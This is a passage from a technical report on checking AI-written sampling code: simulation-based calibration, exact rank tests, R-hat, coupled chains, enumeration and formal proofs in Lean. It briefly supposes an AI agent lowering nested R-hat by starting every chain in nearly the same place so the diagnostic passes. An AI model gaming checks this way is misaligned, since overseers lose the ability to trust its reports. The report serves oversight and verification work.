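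Modrák and colleagues prove that if a posterior is wrong in any way, some test quantity that depends on the data will reveal it. One such quantity is the correct posterior density divided by the program's, but calculating it requires the correct answer, so the theorem does not give testers a practical method. They also built a posterior that gave too many low ranks for some datasets and too many high ranks for others. The errors cancelled out, so the parameters passed overall, but testing the absolute value of a parameter exposed the problem almost immediately. They found it hard to think of an accidental mistake that would produce this pattern. Testing many more quantities to guard against such cases would raise the false-alarm rate, or reduce the test's power if the tester corrects for the number of quantities.

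### Testing near the real data

SBC tests a program on datasets from the whole prior, but a researcher usually wants to know whether it works on one real dataset. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, adapt the method to answer this:

1. Run the program on the real data to get posterior draws.
2. Take one of these draws as the true value and simulate a new dataset from it.
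3. Run the program on the real and simulated data together.
4. Rank the true value among the new draws, and repeat with other draws from the first run.

This works because the posterior after some data can serve as the prior for further data. If the program is correct, the ranks are uniform, as before.

Säilynoja and colleagues tried posterior SBC on a model with 50 groups of five observations each, written in two mathematically equivalent forms. Ordinary SBC with 500 datasets found no problem with either form. On data with widely differing groups and little noise, posterior SBC showed that only one form gave correct results. On data with similar groups and a lot of noise, that form clearly failed and the other did much better. Each form is hard to sample for some datasets, but these are rare enough under the prior that ordinary SBC's averaging hid the errors. Stan's diagnostics also gave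 warnings, but they could not show the direction or size of the error.

Focusing on the real data can also save time. For a model of lynx and hare populations, ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours to run 250 fits, because the prior often generated strange datasets that were slow to fit. Posterior SBC ran 500 fits in 2.5 hours. Ordinary SBC also suggested a fault that did not appear near the real data.

In another experiment, neural networks trained to produce posteriors passed ordinary SBC. On two real datasets from a decision-making study, posterior SBC showed that one network produced badly wrong posteriors for how long people take to process what they see. A trained network produces new posteriors in well under a second, so the extra check takes almost no computing time.

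An agent could easily get step 3 wrong by running the program on the simulated data alone. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) shows that even exact computation then appears faulty. Suppose the prior is standard normal and the one real observation is 1, with standard normal noise. The true values are drawn from a posterior centred on 0.5, but each new fit uses the original prior, which pulls its answer towards 0. On average, the true value lies 0.35 standard deviations above the centre of the new posterior, and changing the program to remove this difference would introduce an error.

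Posterior SBC uses the program under test to produce the true values, so it relies on errors being inconsistent between the two runs. A program that always returns the prior makes a consistent error, though Säilynoja and colleagues consider such errors very unlikely. The true values and the later draws all come from the prior, so the parameters' ranks are uniform despite the error. Ranking the likelihood, as Säilynoja and colleagues also do, would still reveal it.

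### Exact tests for dependent draws

Geweke's test and SBC are both harder to use on slowly mixing chains. The tester needs a standard error that accounts for the dependence between steps for Geweke's test, and has to work out how many steps to skip between draws for SBC. If the tester underestimates the dependence, a correct sampler fails.

Gandy and Scott avoid this with two tests whose false-alarm rates do not depend on how quickly the chain mixes. In the *exact two-sample test*, the tester draws θ from the prior and data from the model given θ, then runs the sampler for a few steps starting from that θ. Because θ is already an exact posterior draw, a correct sampler preserves its distribution after any number of steps. The tester repeats this from scratch to get independent pairs of θ and data, then uses any ordinary two-sample test to compare them with fresh pairs drawn directly from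 the model.

The *exact rank test* compares several draws for the same dataset. Gandy and Scott place the true value at a random position in the chain, because its rank would not be uniform if it always came first, since the nearest draws would resemble it more than later ones do. For a sequence of five draws, the tester might randomly pick position 4 for the true value. The sampler runs one step from the true value to fill position 5, then returns to the true value and runs three steps to fill positions 3, 2 and 1. If the sampler is correct, the rank of the true value among the five is exactly uniform.

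This requires the sampler to be *reversible*, meaning that once it has reached its target distribution, any sequence of draws is as likely as the same sequence in reverse. Metropolis–Hastings is reversible, but a sampler that updates several unknowns in a fixed order generally is not, even if each update is.

Gandy and Scott compared the tests on a model in which y is the sum of two unknowns and a little noise. The data determine the sum precisely but say little about either unknown, so a sampler that updates one at a time moves very slowly. They planted three errors. One used a plus sign instead of a minus in the conditional mean, another used standard deviations where the formula for the conditional variance needs variances, and the third cut each conditional distribution off at its mean, keeping either the left or the right half at random. Each test combined five quantities and had an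 intended false-alarm rate of 1%. Both exact tests ran inside the sequential procedure. Over 10,000 repetitions, the tests rejected the samplers this often:

| Sampler | Exact two-sample | Exact rank | Geweke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, random update order | 0.7% | 0.8% | 52.3% |
| Correct, fixed update order | 0.9% | 76.9% | 44.1% |
| Wrong mean | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong variance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
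| Truncated | 0.6% | 100% | 51.6% |

Geweke's test rejected correct samplers about half the time, so its rejections of the truncated sampler are uninformative. The rank test has a high false-alarm rate for the fixed-order sampler because that sampler is not reversible. A tester can avoid this problem by testing each update separately.

The truncation error left the joint distribution of parameters and data unchanged because the left and right halves balanced out over many datasets, so neither the two-sample test nor Geweke's test could detect it with any number of draws. The rank test detected it every time because it compares draws for a single dataset, where the halves do not balance.

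The choice of test quantity also mattered here. In the two-sample test, the likelihood detected the wrong variance every time, while the other four quantities did no better than chance. In the rank test, the likelihood alone did not detect the truncation error, but the product of the two unknowns always did.

SBC did badly in the same comparison. Gandy and Scott estimated the effective sample size from the first 1,000 steps of each chain, and the estimate was much too high. As a result, the draws they kept were still strongly correlated, and SBC raised far too many false alarms. In a second experiment with only 100 initial steps, SBC rejected the correct sampler in every trial. Gandy and Scott deliberately chose an extreme, difficult case, and a much longer run would have helped. But a tester who sees only the rejection cannot tell whether the sampler is wrong or just slow.

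The second experiment also showed an advantage of Geweke's test. The planted error was a prior mean of 10 instead of 0, which hardly affects any single posterior. The exact tests rejected this sampler only 1–2% of the time, while Geweke's test rejected it 91% of the time. Geweke's test generates new data from each new parameter, so the error accumulates. However, it also rejected the correct sampler in 10% of trials. Gandy and Scott then extended the exact tests to update the data repeatedly too, and ran them for much longer. The extended tests detected the error in 99% and 97% of trials. With the same amount of computing, Geweke's test detected it every time, and its false-alarm rate was the intended 1%.

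Both exact tests also rejected a published sampler that jumps between models of different sizes, which other researchers had already proved incorrect. *An MCMC hypothesis test to check a claimed sampler* (2025) applied a related method to a published sampler for the G-Wishart distribution, a distribution over matrices, and concluded that it does not draw from the stated distribution. The error seems reasonably small, but the paper points out that it is hard to know how much even a small error will affect the results when the sampler is one step in a larger chain.

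### Shared mistakes

All these tests compare the program with simulated data, so they depend on the code that simulates the data. Suppose the specification gives a prior standard deviation of 2, but an AI agent reads the 2 as a variance in both the data generator and the sampler. The ranks are uniform because the two pieces of code agree, but the sampler draws from the wrong posterior. For the same reason, a misspecified model can pass if the code implements it correctly.

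An overseer can reduce this risk by writing the generator themselves, or by having someone else write it from the specification without seeing the sampler. This is often practical because simulating data is usually much simpler than inferring what produced it. In the example with ordered proportions, generating a true value only required drawing ordinary proportions and sorting them, while the sampler needed a page of algebra. If the test fails, the fault may be in either piece of code, but the two are unlikely to contain the same mistake when the generator is written independently.

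The simulated data must also resemble real data in format. If real datasets have missing values and the generator never produces any, the test never runs the code that handles them. The method also needs a prior that the tester can draw from. A "flat" prior that gives equal weight to every real number is not a probability distribution, so the tester would have to replace it.

### The cost in fits

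SBC runs the whole program once for each simulated dataset. On one machine, 500 fits take about eight hours if each fit takes a minute, or three weeks if each takes an hour. The fits are independent, so they can run in parallel on many machines. Talts and colleagues ran all their examples on computing clusters, and each example took at most a few hours.

Even 500 fits can detect only fairly large errors. By the formula for testing a single number, the posterior variance must be wrong by about 24% or more for 500 fits to detect the error with 90% power at a 1% false-alarm rate. Detecting a 2% error would take about 74,000 fits. In the simplified cluster model with 100 data values, the 0.51 typo shifts each posterior by about 0.13 standard deviations, and SBC would need roughly 800 fits to detect it.

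Cutting the number of draws per fit saves less computing time than one might expect. Modrák and colleagues note that most methods need a long warm-up before they produce usable draws, and that checking whether a chain has converged takes the equivalent of at least 100 independent draws. The exact tests can need far less computation, since Gandy and Scott used only five steps or draws per dataset in their first experiment. But Stan's default sampler tunes itself to each posterior during warm-up, so even a short test can't begin until most of a full fit is done.

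## What convergence diagnostics show

Convergence diagnostics need only one fit, while simulation-based calibration needs hundreds. Programs such as Stan calculate the diagnostics automatically, so they are the check a user is most likely to see. They measure whether the chains in a fit agree with each other, so they are better at detecting slow mixing than errors in the code.

### R-hat

The user runs several chains from different starting points, discards the early *warm-up* steps, and looks at one unknown quantity at a time. Let W be the average variance within a chain, V the variance of the chains' means, and N the number of draws per chain. Then

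R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + V/W).

Suppose four chains of 1,000 draws have means of 9, 10, 10 and 11, and each chain has a variance of 4. The means have a variance of 0.67, so R-hat is √(0.999 + 0.67/4), or about 1.08. With means of 9.9, 10, 10 and 10.1, R-hat would be 1.00. In the earlier example of two humps centred at −10 and 10, one chain in each hump gives an R-hat of about 14.

Gelman and Rubin introduced R-hat in 1992 and accepted values up to 1.1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend a limit of 1.01 and at least four chains, because R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before the chains converge. The modern version also fixes three faults in the original:

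| Problem with the chains | Why the original R-hat is near 1 | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All drift in the same way | Their means are equal | *Split*: treat the two halves of each chain as separate chains |
| One is off-centre, and the target has infinite variance | W is so large that it hides the difference | *Rank-normalize*: rank all the draws together and convert the ranks to points on a bell curve |
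| One has too little spread | Its mean is correct | *Fold*: repeat the calculation with each draw's distance from the median |

The reported R-hat is the larger of two rank-normalized values, one calculated with folding and one without, both from split chains. Splitting can make a big difference. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives an example in which the original R-hat is 1 and the split version is 1.56.

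Even the modern version of R-hat detects only fairly large disagreements between chains. In simulations by Vehtari and colleagues, R-hat rose above 1.01 only when one chain in four was off-centre by about a third of a standard deviation, or had less than three-quarters of the others' standard deviation.

### Effective sample size and divergent transitions

Chains that agree may still be too short to give precise answers. If ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring draws, ρ₂ the correlation between draws two steps apart, and so on, then S draws have an effective sample size of

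S / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)).

In the earlier example, where the correlations are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, the denominator is 19. A program usually has to estimate the correlations from the draws, and the estimates for draws that are far apart are mostly noise. A common rule is to add the estimates in neighbouring pairs and stop when a pair's sum is no longer positive.

Vehtari and colleagues also include the differences between chains when they estimate effective sample size. If the chains are stuck in separate humps, the estimate falls to roughly the number of humps found, while an estimate from a single chain can be far too high. They recommend an effective sample size of at least 400, which keeps the standard error of an average to at most about 5% of the posterior standard deviation. Because chains often explore the extremes more slowly than the middle, they calculate a separate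 effective sample size for the 5% and 95% quantiles. *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression* (2026) applies the limits of 1.01 for R-hat and 400 for effective sample size to a published R package.

Stan's default method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, provides another warning sign. It simulates, in small time steps, a ball rolling from the chain's current position over a surface whose lowest points are the most probable values. The ball's total energy should stay almost constant. If the calculated energy suddenly changes by a large amount, Stan reports a *divergent transition*. This usually means the steps are too long for a sharply curved part of the target. The chain then tends to stay out of that part, which biases the results.

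### Chains that agree on the wrong distribution

The formulas for R-hat and effective sample size don't contain the target distribution. The blog post *Jacobian Adjustments* shows why this matters, using a gamma distribution with density p(x) = x²e^(−x)/2 for positive x and a mean of 3 as the target. A Metropolis sampler that adds normal noise to x works correctly but wastes many proposals on negative values. To avoid this, the programmer adds the noise to log x instead and changes nothing else. An AI agent asked to speed up a sampler could easily do the same.

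The old acceptance rule uses the ratio p(x*)/p(x), where x* is the proposal. The new proposals are symmetric in log x but not in x, so the correct ratio is

p(x*) x* / (p(x) x).

Without the extra factor x*/x, the chain gives log x a density proportional to p(x). Dividing by x converts this to the density of x, which is xe^(−x), another gamma distribution, with a mean of 2. The probability of a value above 5 falls from 12.5% to 4.0%, and the total variation distance from the target is 0.27.

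The faulty chain mixes well and converges quickly to the wrong distribution. Four chains of 10,000 steps would all have means near 2, with an R-hat of 1.00 and an effective sample size in the thousands. Running them longer would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Any test that uses the target, such as simulation-based calibration, would easily expose this error.

Other small mistakes have the same effect. *Jumping off the edge of the world* (2011) notes that a Metropolis sampler must record its current value again whenever it rejects a proposal. Suppose the target gives 0 a probability of 0.9 and 1 a probability of 0.1, and the sampler always proposes the other value. If it records only accepted moves, every chain alternates between 0 and 1, so the chains agree even though each value appears half the time.

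R-hat can reveal an implementation error if the faulty chain never settles. In the forum post *Example Kernel*, abie describes a home-made Metropolis sampler that looked plausible on a normal target but returned values outside the interval from 0 to 1 when the target was uniform on that interval. The code apparently gave points outside the interval the same density as points inside. Such a chain wanders further and further from the interval, so separate chains would disagree and R-hat would be high.

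### Chains that all miss the same region

Correct code can also produce chains that agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a target has two peaks, and a chain started at a random point reaches the second peak 5% of the time. Four chains will all miss it 81% of the time, and 59 chains are needed for a 95% chance that at least one reaches it.

*Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (Brown, 2026) proves that R-hat and similar diagnostics can indicate convergence even when the results are inaccurate, for a sampler whose proposals don't depend on its current position. People use this algorithm to correct draws from generative AI models. For example, 40% of the target's probability might lie in a region that only one proposal in a million reaches, while the proposals fit the target perfectly elsewhere. Four chains of 1,000 steps then have a 99.6% chance of never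 entering the region. In that case, R-hat would be about 1.00 and the effective sample size about 4,000, even though the draws would miss 40% of the target's probability.

For this algorithm, theory can be a better guide than the output to how many steps are needed. Brown shows that, under certain conditions in high dimensions, the number is very roughly e^K, where K is the relative entropy, a measure of how poorly the proposals fit the target. If K is 20, the algorithm needs about 500 million steps.

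Vehtari and colleagues found a similar failure in a standard model of how coaching affects test scores in eight schools. When the effects hardly vary between schools, the posterior narrows into a funnel that is difficult for the sampler to enter. They ran four chains of 400,000 steps, discarded the first half of each, and kept every 200th draw of the rest. R-hat and the effective sample size looked normal, but all four chains had explored the narrowest part of the funnel badly. The posterior mean was more than three standard deviations (presumably of simulation error) from the value given by a better-behaved version of the model. Keeping only every 200th draw had removed the long runs of repeated values that would have revealed the problem. Warnings about divergent transitions still revealed it, so an overseer should ask for these warnings and the complete chains as well as a summary table.

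Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset (2021), in *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences*, measured how often diagnostics stop a chain too early. For 509 networks, they compared the draws at the point where a diagnostic indicated convergence with draws from much longer runs. R-hat stopped too early significantly often in two of the eight types of random network they studied. Raftery–Lewis, another common diagnostic, did so for more than 90% of networks.

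### Correct programs that fail

A high R-hat or a low effective sample size often means only that the target distribution is hard to sample. When Vehtari and colleagues ran the eight-schools model with 1,000 draws per chain, the effective sample size for the variation between schools was 67. They then rewrote the model so that the sampler worked with each school's effect as a multiple of that variation. The posterior was the same, but every diagnostic passed. They also ran the original form in a different program, JAGS, where R-hat was 1.08 after 1,000 steps per chain and 1.01 after 10,000.

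An overseer should try a longer run or an equivalent form of the model, and test the code separately, before asking an agent to change it.

R-hat can also wrongly indicate that short chains have not converged. Even after a perfect warm-up, it stays near √(1 + 1/E), where E is the effective sample size of one chain, so it falls to 1.01 only when each chain has about 50 effective draws. Graphics processors can now run thousands of chains at once, in which case one draw from each may be enough. In a two-dimensional example in *Nested R̂* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), 512 chains reached the desired precision after one draw each, but R-hat could still be above 1.01 after 1,000.

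Margossian and colleagues propose an alternative, *nested R-hat*, for which they start a group of chains at each starting point and compare the groups' means. Averaging over a group removes most of the random variation but leaves any influence of the starting point. With one draw from each of 128 chains per group, a suitable limit is √(1 + 1/128 + 0.0001), or about 1.004. They tested this on six targets with 16 groups. When nested R-hat was close to 1, the errors were about as small as expected from converged chains. On a target with two peaks, the chains never converged and nested R-hat stayed high.

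Nested R-hat can still be low when groups of chains agree on a wrong answer. For a bell-shaped target, Margossian and colleagues prove that agreement is reliable only if the starting points are spread widely enough compared with their average distance from the target's mean. An agent could lower R-hat by starting every chain in nearly the same place, so the overseer should choose the starting points or at least inspect them.

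### Bounds from coupled chains

*Coupled chains* can put a limit on the remaining bias. Two chains run the same algorithm, with one L steps ahead of the other. Each behaves normally by itself, but they share random numbers in a way that lets them land on exactly the same value, after which they move together. Corenflos and Dau (2025), in *General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, describe a bound that Niloy Biswas and others published in 2019. If the leading chain meets the other at its step τ, the total variation distance from the target after t steps is at most the average of

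max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The bound works because the distribution at step t differs from the one at step t + L by at most the probability that the two chains have not yet met. Adding the differences from t to t + L, from t + L to t + 2L, and so on covers the whole distance to the limit.

Suppose a user runs 1,000 pairs with L = 100. By step 600, 990 pairs have met, and the other ten meet during the next 100 steps. For t = 500, the formula gives 1 for those ten pairs and 0 for the rest, so the estimated bound is 0.01, a figure that R-hat does not provide.

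The bound assumes that the algorithm preserves the target. For the faulty gamma sampler, the bound would fall towards zero because the chain converges, but to the wrong distribution, and the true distance from the target stayed at 0.27. The user also has to write code for the coupling, which may contain errors, and for some difficult targets nobody knows a coupling that makes the chains meet quickly.

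Recent work extends the method. *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression* (2025) uses coupled chains to check theoretical convergence rates. *Multi-Marginal Couplings for Metropolis-Hastings* (2026) couples many chains at once, and in a one-dimensional test 16 chains gave the tightest bound. Corenflos and Dau give each chain an initial weight equal to the target density divided by the starting density. When two chains meet, they share their weights equally, and the resulting weights give bounds on several measures of distance without requiring a choice of L. These bounds are looser than the 2019 bound and also assume that the algorithm is correct.

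However, the weights could help test that assumption. At the start, the weighted average of any quantity estimates its true mean under the target, and a correct algorithm keeps it there. With the faulty gamma sampler, the average would drift from 3 to 2. The test works only if the starting distribution is close enough to the target for the weights to be reasonably even, which is rare when there are many unknowns.

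### Comparing chains with a trusted program

R-hat becomes evidence of correctness when some of the chains come from a trusted program. If four chains from the faulty gamma sampler each have mean 2 and variance 2, and four from a correct one each have mean 3 and variance 3, then V is 0.29, W is 2.5 and R-hat is about 1.06. R-hat is 1.00 when computed from either program's chains alone. A benchmark for AI-written samplers, described in a later section, uses this kind of comparison.

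*The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) calculates R-hat for every pair of chains and links the pairs whose R-hat is below a threshold. It is mainly meant to find targets with several humps, but it could also help explain why two programs disagree. If the chains group by starting point and each group contains chains from both programs, the target probably has separate humps. If each program's chains form their own group, one of the programs is probably wrong. The method assumes that R-hat stays above 1 for any two different distributions, but the original R-hat does not when their means are equal.

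The R-hat limit of 1.01 is too lenient for comparing two programs. With four chains from each, it misses a shift in the mean of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, however long the chains are. Comparing the two means directly, using their standard errors, becomes more sensitive as the runs get longer. With an effective sample size of 4,000 per program, this comparison detects a shift of about 0.09 standard deviations with 90% power at a 1% false-alarm rate. A variance that is 2% too large would leave R-hat at 1.00, and detecting it by comparing variances directly would require an effective sample size of about 150,000 per program.

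## Checking the program text by enumeration and proof

An overseer of AI-written code can usually read and change the program as well as run it, and so can replace some statistical tests with exact ones. Exact tests have no false alarms and can find very small errors.

### Four versions of one sampler

Tim Vieira's blog post *testing randomized algorithms* contains four Python versions of a small sampler, three of them wrong. The sampler picks an item from a list with given probabilities, but it may return only items that meet a condition. It works as follows:

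1. Draw items until one meets the condition. Remove each rejected item from the list and add its probability to a total, ψ.
2. Continue drawing from the remaining items until one meets the condition again, and remove any further rejects.
3. Return the item accepted in the first round with a weight of (1 − ψ)/(n + 1), where n is the number of rejections in both rounds.

For each permitted item, the average weight should equal the item's original probability, counting the weight as zero whenever the program returns something else. Vieira ran each version 1,000 times on a four-item list and added up the differences between the averages and their correct values. He then calculated the same error exactly:

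| Version | Error in 1,000 runs | Exact error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.025 | 0.00000000000000006 |
| Uses 1 + ψ instead of 1 − ψ | 0.163 | 0.160 |
| Uses n + 2 instead of n + 1 | 0.174 | 0.180 |
| Adds to ψ in both rounds | 0.052 | 0.050 |

The correct version's error of 0.025 is due to chance, while the last version's 0.052 comes mostly from a real fault. A tester could not tell this from the two numbers alone, and would have to work out how much error to expect from 1,000 runs of a correct program or run the programs more times.

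### Visiting every branch

The exact errors come from listing every way the program can run. Suppose the list has two items, A with probability 0.6, which meets the condition, and B with probability 0.4, which does not. There are only three possible runs:

| Draws | Probability | Correct weight | Weight if ψ grows in both rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, A | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, A | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
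| B, A, A | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average weight | | 0.600 | 0.552 |

The average should be 0.6, the probability of A, so the last version is wrong. A statistical test would need about 650 runs to detect this error with 90% power at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Vieira's code finds the possible runs automatically. Every random choice in the sampler goes through a function called `draw`, which the tester replaces with a *tracer*:

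1. At each call to `draw`, record the possible outcomes and their probabilities as branches of a tree, and follow one of them.
2. When the program finishes, multiply the probabilities along the path to get the probability of that run. Record it with the output.
3. Mark the path as used and run the program again, following only unused paths.
4. Stop when the unused paths have no probability left.

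For the faulty three-card shuffle, the tracer would compute the exact probability of every order in 27 runs, while a statistical test needs about 1,200 runs even if it targets the affected orders.

The number of paths grows quickly. A correct shuffle has 40,320 paths for eight cards and about 8 × 10⁶⁷ for a full deck. Vieira argues that tests should use small cases anyway, as long as they exercise the program's logic. He applied the tracer to a more complicated algorithm that extends three sequences in parallel and sometimes replaces weak ones with copies of stronger ones. The tracer found that the algorithm's estimate of a quantity equal to 1 averaged 1, up to rounding. If the code had divided the total for the three sequences by four instead of three, the average would have been 0.75. Vieira points out that this mistake is almost invisible on a plot of one long run, because dividing by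 M + 1 instead of M, the number of sequences, matters less as M grows.

Enumerating a small case can miss a fault that affects only large inputs. Continuous draws are also hard to enumerate, since a single call to Python's `random.random()` has 2⁵³ possible results. A program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads has infinitely many paths, but the total probability of all paths after the 30 shortest is about one in a billion. If the tester records only those 30, any probability calculated from them will be off by at most that amount.

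The tracer replaces the function that normally makes the random choices, so it cannot find a fault in that function. It also fails if the program gets randomness from anywhere else, such as a direct call to the library's generator that an agent may have left in the code. The overseer should therefore replay a few paths and check that each gives the same output every time.

### Checking formulas at random points

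Samplers for Bayesian models mostly draw continuous values. Many are *Gibbs samplers*, which update one unknown x at a time by drawing it from p(x | z), its distribution given the data and all the other unknowns, z. This conditional density equals p(x, z)/p(z). Since p(z) does not depend on x, the conditional density must be proportional to the joint density p(x, z). This is the reason for the identity from Grosse and Duvenaud introduced earlier:

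p(x′ | z)/p(x | z) = p(x′, z)/p(x, z).

The right-hand side comes almost directly from the model's definition, while the left-hand side usually requires algebra, where mistakes are more likely. A wrong formula can pass this check at randomly chosen points only if it is off by a constant factor, which would be harmless, or if the joint density contains the same mistake.

The check catches the earlier typo of 0.51 for 0.5 in the clustering example. If the squared distances add up to 100 and the tester compares variances of 1 and 2, the logarithms of the two sides differ by 0.5. The check allows a difference of 10⁻¹⁰, so the code fails, and the tester avoids the hundreds of fits that simulation-based calibration would need.

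The identity check cannot detect a wrong sampling step because it draws no samples. In Grosse and Duvenaud's code, one function calculates the normal density and another draws from it. NumPy's normal generator expects a standard deviation. If an agent passed it a variance of 4, the draws would have a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, but the density function would still satisfy the identity to ten decimal places. Grosse and Duvenaud therefore suggest testing each drawing function separately by comparing the averages of many draws with their known values. This is a statistical test, but draws from a single standard distribution take little time. A program can also have every formula correct but use an out-of-date value of one unknown when it updates another, so the complete sampler still needs its own test.

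Random points can miss special cases too. The clustering code has a separate branch for empty clusters. Random points will rarely reach that branch if there are many data points and few clusters, so the tester should construct a case with an empty cluster.

*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* gives a rough idea of how useful these checks are, based on a project with several complicated estimators built on MCMC. The identity, together with a similar exact check for a non-random method, caught the vast majority of the bugs the team found. Geweke's test and comparisons with exactly calculated answers caught only a handful, and comparing the estimators with each other caught none. The checks that came first had an advantage, because they removed bugs that later ones might have found.

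### What a proof about a sampler covers

Enumeration checks one small input at a time, while a proof can cover every input. In a *formal proof*, every step follows fixed logical rules, so a program called a *proof assistant* can check the proof. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used proof assistants.

A theorem about a sampler has three parts: the permitted inputs, the program and the distribution of its output. Zilken, Batz and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants*, write this for a die with n sides as

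{n > 0} C {c ~ uniform(0, …, n − 1)}.

This means that if n is positive before program C runs, the result c is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − 1. The probabilities must be exactly equal, and the theorem must hold for infinitely many values of n.

One program they verify is the Fast Dice Roller, published by Lumbroso, which turns fair coin tosses into rolls of a die. In Python it looks like this:

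```python
def roll(n):
    v, c = 1, 0
    while v < n:
        v, c = 2 * v, 2 * c + random.getrandbits(1)
        if c >= n:
            v, c = v - n, c - n
    return c
```

With n = 5, three tosses bring v to 8 and make c equally likely to be any number from 0 to 7. The program returns 0 to 4 unchanged. It turns 5, 6 and 7 into 0, 1 and 2, sets v to 3, and continues from there instead of discarding the tosses already made.

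The proof uses an *invariant*, a fact that remains true each time the loop repeats. Invariants for ordinary programs usually describe the values of variables, but this one describes a distribution: for any given v below n, c is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to v − 1. The proof has three steps:

1. At the start, v is 1 and c is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Doubling c and adding a fair bit turns v equally likely values into 2v equally likely values. If the program subtracts n from the values that are n or more, the results are again equally likely, and the new v is the number of them.
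3. When the loop ends, v is at least n and c is below n. The values from 0 to n − 1 are still equally likely, as required.

Suppose an agent tries to simplify the last assignment by changing it to `v, c = v - n, 0`. With n = 5, the program would return 0 and 1 with probability 31.25% each and the other three numbers with 12.5% each. The second step of the proof would fail, because after the assignment v would be 3 but c would always be 0.

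The invariant shows that the outputs are equally likely, but not that the program ever stops. A program that ran forever would also have equally likely outputs, because each would have probability zero. Zilken and colleagues call this weaker result *partial correctness*. They use existing methods to prove separately that the Fast Dice Roller stops with probability 1, and do the same for the Fast Loaded Dice Roller, which gives each outcome a chosen probability. For the loaded roller, partial correctness means only that no outcome is more likely than it should be. An overseer should therefore check whether an agent has proved only partial correctness or also that the program stops with probability 1.

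### Verified samplers in use

de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, present SampCert, a Lean library with more than 12,000 lines of proof. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody's record can noticeably change the probability of any result. The guarantee depends on the noise having the right distribution.

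One of SampCert's samplers draws whole numbers z from the discrete Laplace distribution, which has a scale t:

P(z) = (e^(1/t) − 1)/(e^(1/t) + 1) × e^(−|z|/t).

Lean treats the program as a function that gives each output a probability, and the theorem is that this function equals the formula for every positive fraction t. The sampler draws a size and a sign separately, and starts again if it gets "minus zero". Without the restart, zero would be accepted with either sign, and its probability at t = 1 would be 63% instead of 46%.

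The size comes from a loop that counts trials until the first failure. If each trial succeeds with probability s, the count should be n with probability (1 − s)sⁿ⁻¹. De Medeiros and colleagues prove that the loop returns n with this probability when it is cut off after n + 1 passes, and that allowing more passes does not change the probability. They then show that the probabilities for all n add up to 1, so the loop stops with probability 1.

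A proof also makes it safer to optimise the code. SampCert contains two algorithms for discrete Laplace noise, one faster at small scales and the other at large ones, and switches between them. Both are proved to produce the same distribution, so the privacy proofs needed only superficial changes. The resulting sampler for the discrete Gaussian distribution, a whole-number version of the bell curve, was more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation by the algorithm's designers. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's samplers in its privacy products.

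*Formally Verified Samplers From Probabilistic Programs With Loops and Conditioning* (2022) presents Zar, a compiler proved correct in Coq. The user describes a discrete distribution in a short program, which may include loops and conditions on the result, and Zar turns it into a sampler that uses fair random bits. The proof covers the compiler, so each sampler doesn't need its own proof. An agent could write the short program and leave the sampling code to Zar, and the overseer would only have to check the program.

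Both tools handle only discrete distributions. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (2026) extends formal proof to exact samplers for the continuous Gaussian, exponential and Laplace distributions. A program can't finish writing out a real number with infinitely many digits, so the proofs deal with discrete approximations that the program can produce in a finite number of steps.

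### Proofs written by AI

AI has made proofs much easier to obtain. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that language models working with proof assistants now produce machine-checked proofs that programs are correct. It adds that checking a finished proof takes little compute. An overseer therefore does not have to trust the agent that wrote the proof.

Corenflos (2026), in *Metropolized backward sampling for conditional sequential Monte Carlo*, gives an example for a new sampler. The sampler reconstructs how a hidden quantity changed over time from noisy measurements, by choosing among several candidate values at each time. Ordinary methods often choose the current candidate again, which slows the chain. Corenflos uses a *forced move*, which proposes a different candidate whenever possible. If the candidates should have probabilities p₁, p₂ and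 so on, the probability of moving from i to j is

F(i, j) = pⱼ / max(1 − pᵢ, 1 − pⱼ).

Multiplying by pᵢ gives an expression that stays the same when i and j are swapped. Moves from i to j are then as common as moves from j to i, so the step preserves the target distribution.

An AI model formalised the paper's main results in Lean, including the proof that the whole sampler is reversible. Corenflos gave the model his proofs, but it departed from them in five places, in one case replacing an appeal to an earlier theorem with a direct calculation. Corenflos documents these differences and states that the formal theorems match those in the paper.

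This proof concerns a mathematical algorithm, not the code that ran the experiments. Other AI-written proofs about random programs may concern a different property. In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), language models design randomised search algorithms and prove their running times in Lean, but these proofs do not establish the distribution of the algorithms' outputs.

Informal AI reasoning is weaker evidence than a checked proof. *DPrivBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' reasoning about differential privacy, recommends such reasoning for designing algorithms and for first checks, but describes verified libraries as essential for deployment. In *verifying probabilistic code from ChatGPT*, Román (2024) asked ChatGPT to solve a decision problem using a library whose programs can be formally analyzed. But the check he ran was a Metropolis–Hastings estimate of 999.1, close to the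 maximum of 1,000, which supports the answer without proving anything about the code.

### The specification

A proof assistant cannot check whether a theorem is the one the overseer wanted. *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026), a theoretical paper on sampling that comes with a large Lean library, warns that Lean certifies the formal statement but not that it matches the printed one. The two were therefore compared separately. If an agent puts the same misreading into both the theorem and the code, Lean will accept a correct proof about the wrong distribution.

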